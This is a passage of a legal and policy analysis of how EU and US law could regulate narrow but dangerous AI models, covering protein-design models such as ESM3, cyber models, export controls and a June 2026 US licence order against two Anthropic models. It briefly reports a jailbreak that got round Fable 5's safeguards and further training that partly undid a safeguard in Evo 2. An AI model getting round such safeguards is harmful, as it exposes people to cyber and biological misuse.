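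Even if the Commission accepted the argument, it would gain little. Only the largest of the three sizes would meet both parts of paragraph 17, and its developer could still argue under paragraph 20 that it performs a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines apply this exception to a model that transcribes speech. That model generates text and took 10^24 operations to train, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

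### Generality within biology

Hopkins also suggests using the exception in paragraph 20 for models that are general within biology. This is the more promising route because the exception has no compute threshold or language requirement. It is also the only part of the guidelines' test that could cover ESM3-open.

ESM3 can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, propose a sequence for a given structure, predict a protein's function and design new proteins. Researchers have built separate tools for some of these tasks. Specialists also use the term "general-purpose" within their own field. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* applies it to ESM-1b, an earlier model in the series. That usage has no legal force, but it shows that calling a protein model general-purpose isn't eccentric.

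The guidelines give mixed support for treating a protein-design model as general-purpose. Under them, a model that only turns text into images may be general-purpose, because its flexible output can serve many distinct tasks. Hopkins reasons that flexible biological output should qualify too. But the guidelines class a model that generates songs from text prompts as narrow if it can do nothing else well, however varied its songs are. They treat models of weather or physical systems similarly. The variety of operations ESM3 performs is therefore a stronger argument for classifying it as general-purpose than the number of different proteins it can design.

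Whether those operations are "distinct tasks" depends on how broadly one describes them. A structural biologist may see four research problems where a judge would see one task, modelling proteins. The Act gives no rule for counting tasks, and the Commission considered it infeasible to list them. The Commission could reasonably decide that ESM3 qualifies, but it would have to explain why a protein model differs from a music or weather model. The word "exceptionally" in paragraph 20 also makes the exception an awkward basis for covering biological models as a class.

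Hopkins's argument is weaker when she extends it to narrow biological models that become powerful in combination. Article 3(63) requires the model itself to perform a wide range of tasks, and treats integration into other systems as a separate condition. If the ability to feed another program were enough, the generality requirement would be almost redundant.

### What Article 51(1)(b) can and cannot do

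Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b) even though its training compute is below 10^25. They call this the easiest short-term remedy. They acknowledge elsewhere, however, that the Commission would first have to find that ESM3 meets the definition in Article 3(63).

The guidelines do not absolutely prevent this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", and paragraph 9 of the guidelines calls for case-by-case assessment and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. But the Commission has also said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that had relied on them could obviously object if the Commission adopted the opposite reading in its first decision about a protein model.

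The Commission would then have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its best argument would be that Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, so the Commission can compare a protein model with other models of biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues cite the original ESM3 paper to show that the model is at the frontier of protein design. That evidence dates from 2024, so the Commission would need current tests.

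The Commission would also need to decide which ESM3 model to designate. The largest is the most capable, but users reach it through the company's service, which filters requests for safety. The open version is harder to control but weaker, particularly on viral proteins. Further training could still make it dangerous, since another team used this method to partly undo a similar safeguard in Evo 2. But the Commission would need firmer evidence about the model it chose than Qureshi and colleagues' subjective assessment.

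Designation would also come late for ESM3. EvolutionaryScale announced the family in June 2024, early enough that the Act's grace period gives it until August 2027 to comply. The duties might lead the company to restrict its hosted models further, but they would have little effect on the open weights. Designation would be more useful for a successor that the company had not yet released.

### When research models are exempt

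The exclusion in Article 3(63) for research, development and prototyping depends on the stage a model has reached. It can apply to even a powerful protein model while the laboratory that trained it keeps it for internal experiments, but it ends if the laboratory later releases the model commercially in the EU.

A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research. Hopkins argues that ESM3-large falls outside it because the model also has commercial applications. A model's scientific subject is not enough to qualify it, since drug companies also do scientific research in order to sell medicines.

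Free downloads are harder to classify. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. When a company releases a small model for free and sells access to larger ones, the free release looks commercial. A university group with nothing to sell has a better argument that it never placed its model on the market, although that model could be just as dangerous.

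A non-commercial licence restricts what users may do with the model, but the company may still have released it as part of its business. Such a licence also disqualifies a general-purpose model from the Act's lighter rules for open-source models, which require a licence that allows commercial use. The same developers later released Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, a set of protein models with up to 6 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. If those models counted as general-purpose, they would have a better claim to the lighter rules, unless the Commission placed them in the systemic-risk tier.

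### A cyber model built on a general-purpose one

By contrast, a model for finding software flaws will usually meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) if its developer starts from a general-purpose language model. The harder question is who its provider is.

If a company adapts its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model throughout its life. Any systemic-risk duties on the original continue to apply, and the company must consider the new cyber capabilities when it assesses risks.

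If another company adapts the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a base model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and a security company uses 3 × 10^23 to adapt it, the adaptation takes 1% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

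Under the guidelines, a company that can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model is in the systemic-risk tier, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider must notify the Commission, and the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

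The rule makes sense for most businesses, because a company that teaches a chatbot about its products should not have to document the whole model. It works less well for dangerous specialisation, because a small amount of carefully chosen training could give a model a serious offensive skill. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that such training significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But it has told companies in its FAQ that they become providers specifically when they exceed one third, which would make that argument harder.

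If the security company isn't the provider, the Commission has no obvious way to impose systemic-risk duties on it by designating the adapted model. The Commission could turn to the base model's provider, but that company may know nothing about the adaptation. ESM3 presents a different problem, because the Commission can easily identify the responsible company but may be unable to show that the model is general-purpose, which it probably can show for the adapted cyber model.

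Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs, can create another gap because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large model. A small cyber model made this way could fall below 10^23 operations. The Commission could still use the exception in paragraph 20 if the model remained broadly capable, but not if it were good only at finding flaws.

### Ways to close the gap

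Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which they consider compatible. The first is the individual decision described above, in which the Commission reads Article 3(63) broadly and then designates the model under Article 51(1)(b). The Commission could do this without new legislation. It would have to publish its decision and inform the provider, and Qureshi and colleagues would prefer it to revise the guidelines soon afterwards.

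Alternatively, the Commission could start by revising the guidelines to drop the language requirement, create an exception to it, or recognise models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. Hopkins also prefers general guidance, because case-by-case decisions may treat similar models differently and leave unexamined models unregulated. The Commission can revise the guidelines on its own, but it cannot use them to extend the Act beyond what the Court of Justice would accept.

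The wording would matter a great deal. If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the largest ESM3 model would meet the criterion, but the open version would still miss it by a factor of at least 37. The criterion would also initially cover large chess and weather models, whose developers would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. A test of generality within a field would cover ESM3-open more directly, provided it dropped the 10^23 threshold. Its drafters would have to define a field and decide how many tasks are enough.

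The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technical developments make it necessary. On 25 August 2026, more than nine months after Hopkins published her proposal, its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* page still listed the July 2025 documents.

The most far-reaching proposal is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the dispute over generality, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on new legislation. They would also have to amend Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to general-purpose models, and Article 55, whose duties apply only to providers of such models. They would have to revise Annex XIII too, because its criteria favour large, broad and widely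 used models.

The remaining proposal is to use other EU laws, including export controls on dual-use goods and the planned Biotech Act, which would not depend on whether a protein model is general-purpose.

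## Other EU clauses for risks that no list names

Several other clauses in EU law can apply to unlisted risks, and none requires a model to be general-purpose. Most would still not cover a protein-design model, because they either apply only to finished AI systems or depend on who will use the model and for what.

Suppose a university laboratory in the EU trains a model similar to the open version of ESM3 and posts the weights online for anyone to download. The model is probably not general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission could not designate it.

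### When a model becomes a system

The AI Act's rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and national enforcement apply to AI systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, a general-purpose model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as an interface. Recital 97 of the Act makes the same point about AI models in general. The laboratory's bare weights are therefore probably not a system. The Act's only duties for models themselves apply to general-purpose models, and this model is not one, so it probably falls outside both sets of rules.

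A regulator could dispute this. Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Laboratories often publish a model's weights with code for running it, and a biologist comfortable with a command line may need nothing more to use the model. The Act doesn't specify how much code turns a model into a system. Even if the package qualified as a system, Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

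The legal position is clearer when someone builds a website where users describe a protein and receive a sequence. The website is an AI system, and whoever offers it under their own name is its provider, which could be a start-up unknown to the laboratory. An order against the start-up could close the website, but the model's weights would stay online.

The start-up might also claim the Act's exemption for scientific research. Its limits are unclear, so the European Commission promised in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) to prioritise guidance on the exemption, including on pre-clinical research for medicines.

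### Adding to the lists

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. The system must be intended for use in one of the annex's eight areas and must pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of recruitment software, but not protein design, however dangerous it was.

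The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, left Article 7 unchanged but postponed the part of the Act that contains it. For Annex III systems, that part now applies from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also dates the Commission's delegated power from 1 August 2024, so it is unclear whether the Commission could amend the list before December 2027. Any amendment would take effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

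Adding an area to Annex III requires new legislation. Under Article 112, the Commission reviews the high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. A review can lead to a proposal to cover biological design, but it imposes no duties by itself.

Legislators can sometimes act quickly after such a review. The European Union used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include these bans, but they apply from 2 December 2026.

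The bans also show how the Act could deal with misuse. They cover both systems intended to produce the banned material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. A similar ban on systems that design toxins would not depend on the developer's intent, but it would still apply to systems rather than to models on their own. The existing bans also exclude unintended outputs that users can obtain only through "significant technical modification". If legislators kept that exclusion, a protein model that became dangerous only after substantial further training could fall outside the ban.

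### National action against risky systems

Since 2 August 2026, national market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU law, have had powers over AI systems that present a risk. *Article 79*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The system doesn't have to be large, widely used or on a list.

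Under Article 79, the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't take adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market. These measures count as justified unless another member state's authority or the Commission objects within three months. But Article 79 doesn't provide for any order if the system complies with the Act. A protein-design website is neither prohibited nor high-risk, so it has very few requirements to breach.

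The Act's recitals, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, are not entirely consistent about which AI systems authorities may act against. According to one, they may act against any that present a risk, although most systems have no specific duties under the Act. Another limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules. The narrower version fits Article 79 better, because the breaches that an authority must report under that article mostly concern the same three groups. The website might breach the transparency rules, for example, by failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The obvious remedy would be a notice on the page, but that would not reduce the risk from the proteins.

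Article 82 goes further by covering systems that comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, if a national authority finds that a compliant system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the operator to remove the risk. The Commission consults the member states and operators concerned and decides whether the measure is justified.

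Article 82 would be useful against unforeseen dangers, but it covers only high-risk systems. An authority could use it against recruitment software that followed every rule and still harmed people, but not against the protein-design website. If legislators deleted "high-risk" from the article, it would cover the website, but they would need a separate provision for the weights.

General product safety law applies to some AI products that are not high-risk, but only if they are consumer products, and a specialist biology tool usually isn't one. Another practical obstacle is that member states have been slower than expected to appoint the national authorities responsible for AI, according to DLA Piper.

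### Export controls on unlisted items

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Exporters need a licence for the items listed in Annex I. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the list includes some biotechnology but not the weights or software of biological AI models. The Commission can update the list only in line with commitments that governments have made in international control regimes, so governments would first have to agree there to control these models.

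Article 4 is the regulation's catch-all clause. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that knows of such an intended use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

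Article 4 is the best suited of these clauses to a narrow model, because the model's size and generality are irrelevant. If the laboratory had not yet published its model and a foreign institute with links to a weapons programme asked for a copy, the authority could inform the laboratory of its concern, much as US officials do with an "is informed" letter. The laboratory would then need a licence to send the weights. The regulation's definition of dual-use items is probably broad enough to cover them, even if the laboratory objected that a file of numbers is neither software nor technology.

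Open publication of a model's weights is harder to control. Under the regulation, an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so posting the weights could count as one. But the laboratory has no particular customer whose plans it could know about, and realising that somebody could misuse the model is different from being aware of an intended use. The authority has more freedom because it only has to say that the item "may be" intended for weapons, though it would still need some reason to connect the upload with such a use.

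The regulation's public-domain exclusion is another obstacle. Notes in Annex I exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Published weights would normally qualify, unless their licence stopped users from sharing them. An authority could argue that these notes limit only the Annex I controls and not Article 4, which covers unlisted items, but it would be odd to control public information more strictly for unlisted items than for listed ones.

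The exclusion also may not cover the act of publishing, since the weights are not public until the laboratory posts them. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published research on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. A district court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. The H5N1 research concerned a listed virus, so an authority would have a weaker case against an unlisted model.

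Article 9 allows a member state to act alone in restricting exports of unlisted items for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Netherlands did this for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. A government could put protein models with specified capabilities on its national list. Exporters in that country would then need a licence whatever their customers intended, although the government would have to say whether the rule covered open publication.

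Under Article 10, authorities in other member states can require a licence for an item on such a list, but only after informing the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that raises security or human-rights concerns. This power again works better for a transfer to a known customer than for a public download.

Qureshi and colleagues point out that export controls also do nothing about a malicious user inside the EU, because a download within the EU is not an export. The controls do not cover an American company such as EvolutionaryScale when it uploads a model from the United States, either.

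### The proposed Biotech Act

The Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, COM(2025) 1022, on 16 December 2025, mainly to help health biotechnology companies bring products to market, but the bill also contains biosecurity provisions. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) explains that member states differ in how they screen products that somebody could seriously misuse, for example synthetic DNA from a dangerous pathogen, and that some have no screening rules at all. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes mandatory screening, record-keeping and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern" that the bill lists.

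Software and AI models do not appear to be among these products. The European Commission discusses AI mostly as a tool that European biotechnology should use more, and refers to the AI Act as the legal framework for AI systems and models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that biosecurity initiatives such as this bill could include risk assessments for biological AI tools, which implies that they found no such duty in the proposal.

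The bill could still make a published model less dangerous. Someone who designs a harmful protein on a computer will often have to order the DNA that encodes it, and screening gives the supplier a chance to refuse. This protection would be weaker against new designs if suppliers only compared orders with known dangerous sequences. The fluorescent protein designed with ESM3, for example, shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. A harmful protein that differed as much from every known toxin might pass that check.

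The bill was still a proposal in spring 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed it as one on 16 April, and the European Commission (2026) added a staff working document on 26 May. The Commission planned a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology and biomanufacturing, for later in 2026. The first bill seems a more natural place for duties on biological AI models because it already deals with misuse.

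### Results for the published model

The table applies each route to the laboratory's model after it has posted the weights.

| Route | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7 | Commission adds a use within an existing Annex III area | Not covered, because no area includes biological design |
| AI Act, Article 112 | Periodic review of the lists | No duties unless legislators amend the Act |
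| AI Act, Article 79 | A system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Probably not covered as bare weights; a website could be, but has few duties to breach |
| AI Act, Article 82 | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Not covered, even as a website |
| Regulation 2021/821, Article 4 | Authority informs the exporter of a possible weapons use, or the exporter is aware of an intended one | Doubtful for a public download; stronger for a private transfer before publication |
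| Regulation 2021/821, Article 9 | Member state restricts an unlisted item | Possible, but only for exports and only if the national rule covers publication |
| Regulation 2021/821, Article 10 | Item is on another state's list and the authority informs the exporter of a concern | Needs a national listing first, and is doubtful for a public download |
| Biotech Act proposal | Product is on the bill's list of products of concern | Model apparently not covered; screening may stop some orders for DNA |

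## The 2020 US export control on geospatial imagery software

Unlike the EU, the US Commerce Department can add an item to its main export-control list on its own and seek international agreement afterwards. In January 2020 it did this with a narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule had no compute threshold and applied regardless of company size or number of users.

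### How the US control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology (the information needed to develop, produce or use something). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the regulations cover all software in the United States and US-origin software anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign software that contains more than a minimal amount of controlled US software and is going to certain countries.

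Exporters need a licence for only some of the items subject to the regulations. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which had about 500 entries in 2012. Each entry gives reasons for control, and these determine which destinations require a licence. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives the label EAR99 to items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most customers in most countries without a licence.

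Sharing software inside the United States can also count as an export. According to Akin Gump, a company may need a licence to give a controlled program's source code to a foreign employee, even one who wrote the program. This rule does not apply to object code (the compiled form that a computer runs) or to permanent residents.

### The holding category

In 2012 BIS created a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control but that no existing entry describes. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that gives the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. The 5 marks a control that the United States imposes alone.

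*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the test for adding an item. BIS must determine, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify control. BIS said it intended the threshold to be fairly high, but it rejected a request to remove the foreign policy ground, which is broad enough to cover many items that offer no military advantage.

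The government is responsible for finding unlisted products that belong in the category, so exporters do not have to ask whether theirs do. Akin Gump explains that officials generally find these products when a company requests a formal classification. They could therefore miss a dangerous tool if its developer never requested one.

A classification lasts for one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed an equivalent control to the relevant international regime. Any further renewal requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that it is in the national security or foreign policy interest. If BIS neither renews the classification nor moves the item to another entry, the item becomes EAR99.

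Companies have few ways to challenge a listing. BIS doesn't publish a proposed rule first, because it thinks advance notice of a licence requirement would probably harm national security. It does consult its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. Companies cannot appeal a listing through the ordinary process, but anyone can ask BIS to amend or revoke the rule.

An entry can describe a class of products or name a particular one by model number. BIS cited an older control-list entry that names specific motion sensors. BIS could therefore, in principle, name a single AI model in the holding category. This would resemble a designation, except that it would bind everyone who exported the model, not just its developer.

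### What the 2020 rule covered

BIS did not name a product in 2020. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) describes a class of software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used on images. The network's purpose had to be to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of data points in a coordinate system, such as a laser scan of a landscape. The software also had to have all four of these features:

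1. It has a graphical interface in which users identify objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples for training.
2. It standardises the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples.
3. It trains the network to detect the chosen object from the samples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify objects in geospatial imagery by matching their rotational patterns.

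Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials reviewed applications case by case. The only licence exception was for certain exports for the US government's own use. Akin Gump called the entry the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

The entry covered only software, not the technology needed to develop or use it. It also described a tool for training networks, so it probably would not have covered a trained network exported without the interface and training functions. A similar entry for protein design would need different wording to cover a model's weights.

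BIS gave little explanation for the control. It repeated the category's general test and said that immediate controls were in the interests of national security. Akin Gump noted that BIS did not identify the security issue behind the rule or define its terms.

BIS published the control as an interim final rule, which took effect on 6 January 2020, and accepted comments until 6 March. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the holding category because the Act's separate procedure for controlling emerging technologies would have required a proposed rule and a comment period before the control began.

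### Whether the control still applies

The control probably lapsed on 6 January 2023, after two renewals. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first renewed it, BIS (2021) recorded that the US government had proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS then renewed the control for a third year, the last ordinarily allowed.

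The temporary control appears to have ended on 6 January 2023, although the official table of items in the holding category still lists the software. The table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives that date as when the software becomes EAR99. In a copy checked in June 2026, the table's amendment history ends with the renewal of January 2022. BIS must publish any extension, so the absence of a later one is strong evidence that the control ended. BIS does not reliably remove expired entries, as the table also still lists an epoxy material whose classification was due to expire in November 2016.

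The software could still be controlled if BIS moved it to a permanent entry elsewhere on the list. BIS does not appear to have announced such a move or the control's lapse.

### Industry's objections

Industry's main complaint was that companies could not tell whether the rule covered them. Jennifer O'Bryan, the chair of Commerce's advisory committee on sensors, thought BIS had meant the control to be narrow, but she said terms such as "rotational patterns" desperately needed definitions (Export Compliance Daily, *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says*, 2020). BIS had consulted advisory committees in place of public comment, and her criticism suggests that this had not made the wording clear enough.

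The rule also did not define "geospatial". Akin Gump pointed out that some readers might limit it to images and laser scans from satellites or surveillance aircraft, while others might include sensors on cars, cameras on buildings or even panoramic phone videos. The law firm Procopio went further and titled its note *U.S. Commerce Department Bans Export of Certain Self-Driving Vehicle Software* (2020). The phrase "specially designed" added to the uncertainty. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) says the phrase's broad definition can sometimes cover software merely capable of use with such a network.

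The four features narrowed the rule considerably, so software was not controlled just because it processed phone video or car sensor data. But a company still had to check its software against each feature immediately, because the rule was already in force.

Industry groups also argued that the control would harm US companies without denying the software to anyone. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association told Export Compliance Daily that companies, universities and governments worldwide could build such software, so foreign customers would buy it elsewhere. The Internet Association (2020) commented that the rule covered widely available machine-learning applications unrelated to national security. Sanjay Kumar, head of the World Geospatial Industry Council, compared supplying software without AI to "supplying a human body without blood".

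The control might also require foreign companies to request a national security review of any planned investment in a US maker of the software, according to JD Supra (2020).

These were early predictions from groups with an interest in the outcome, and they included no figures for lost sales or refused licences. The complaint about definitions is the most convincing, since anyone can check it against the text. The claim about foreign availability is plausible for a common technique, but BIS may have been concerned about one product that performed much better than its rivals.

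Barbara Ryan, a policy adviser to the World Geospatial Industry Council, asked whether BIS could instead have found a way to "surgically go in and just isolate that one company, country or target". An individual decision would have spared the rest of the industry but left other companies free to export similar software.

### Using the same approach for biological and cyber tools

The 2020 rule shows that a government can regulate narrow AI software by describing what the software does. BIS did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software, measure training compute or decide whether the product was general-purpose. A biological or cyber tool could meet the same legal test, since foreign policy reasons are enough. A public rule covering such a tool would apply to every exporter of it, including companies BIS did not know about.

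The description is difficult to write. The 2020 control covered only software with all four features, so a company could avoid it by changing one of them. For example, it could replace the graphical interface with a command line and leave the training method unchanged. The control might still have some effect, because customers without programming skills would find the product harder to use, but a foreign military agency could presumably hire programmers.

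The same problem would arise with a hypothetical entry for protein-design software that generates new sequences and was trained on viruses that infect humans. A developer could leave out the viral data, and a customer could add it later, much as another team did with Evo 2. If an entry covered cyber tools that both find software flaws and write code to exploit them, a company might sell the two functions separately. BIS could cover these variations by requiring fewer features in each entry, but it would then also control more harmless products.

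BIS could instead base an entry on performance, and one commenter on the 2012 rule said that descriptions of software might need to be performance-based. If an entry covered any model that reached a minimum score on a test of exploit-writing, a developer couldn't avoid it by changing the interface. However, BIS would need a reliable test, and exporters would need to be able to run it before each new version left the country.

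Restricting exports directly addresses the risk that a foreign military will analyse satellite images faster, but, like the EU's controls, it would not stop a domestic user from obtaining a biological tool. The 2020 entry did not require developers to test their software or report incidents. A similar entry would do little about open weights, because published software is largely outside the regulations. BIS confirmed in 2012 that technology resulting from fundamental research is outside them too, which could exclude some university work.

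The end date prevents a hurried rule from becoming permanent by default, and it makes officials either justify each renewal or let the control end. But the conditions for renewal concern international negotiations and US interests, and BIS does not have to retest the product. If the Wassenaar Arrangement failed to agree on a dangerous biological model within three years, the model would be no less dangerous, but the US control would end unless the Under Secretary extended it before it expired.

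In a 2026 article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown suggested using the holding category for AI models. The article responded to a June 2026 "is informed" letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to export two of its models. Mayer Brown proposed that BIS could identify the technical parameters shared by models of concern and publish a control based on them. Developers would then know which thresholds worried the government.

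A published entry would treat developers more equally than separate letters would, and developers could check their models against it before release. But the firm did not propose any parameters. General-purpose models often have similar designs, so a list of technical features like the one from 2020 would probably not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. BIS would have to use either tested capability or compute, and a compute threshold would have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. An entry might also have little effect on a model that customers use only through an online service, because lawyers dispute whether remote access counts as an export.

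## The June 2026 US licence order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. It did this by letter, without adding anything to the public control list. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. This was the fastest known use of a US power against specific AI models. The power's legal basis is doubtful for models that customers reach only through an online service, and it would be of little use against models whose weights have been published.

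### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

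Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes him as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide" and for transfers to any foreign person, wherever located. He set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

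On 23 June one of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the law on emergency economic powers.

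Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption included those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. Fable 5, the model built for the public, remained unavailable to everyone for the next four days, although some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

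The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Legion then dropped its case, Sawicki (2026) reported in Law360 on 7 July.

### What went wrong with the safeguards

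The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could help somebody make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control as a last resort after the company refused.

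Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known. After studying the report for two weeks, the company added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. But it said every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

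Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side offered, though the company ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also may not address the government's whole concern. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If that fear was behind the order, other models' ability to find the same few flaws would matter little.

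### How "is informed" letters work

An "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement even for an item on no control list, but it binds only the company that receives it. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters required licences for dealings with specific customers, often in China, and public restrictions sometimes followed. Anthropic also received an "is informed" letter, but it applied to every foreign national in the world.

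Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, reproduced in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the department require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. They do not have to measure training compute, test the item's capabilities or show that anyone has misused it.

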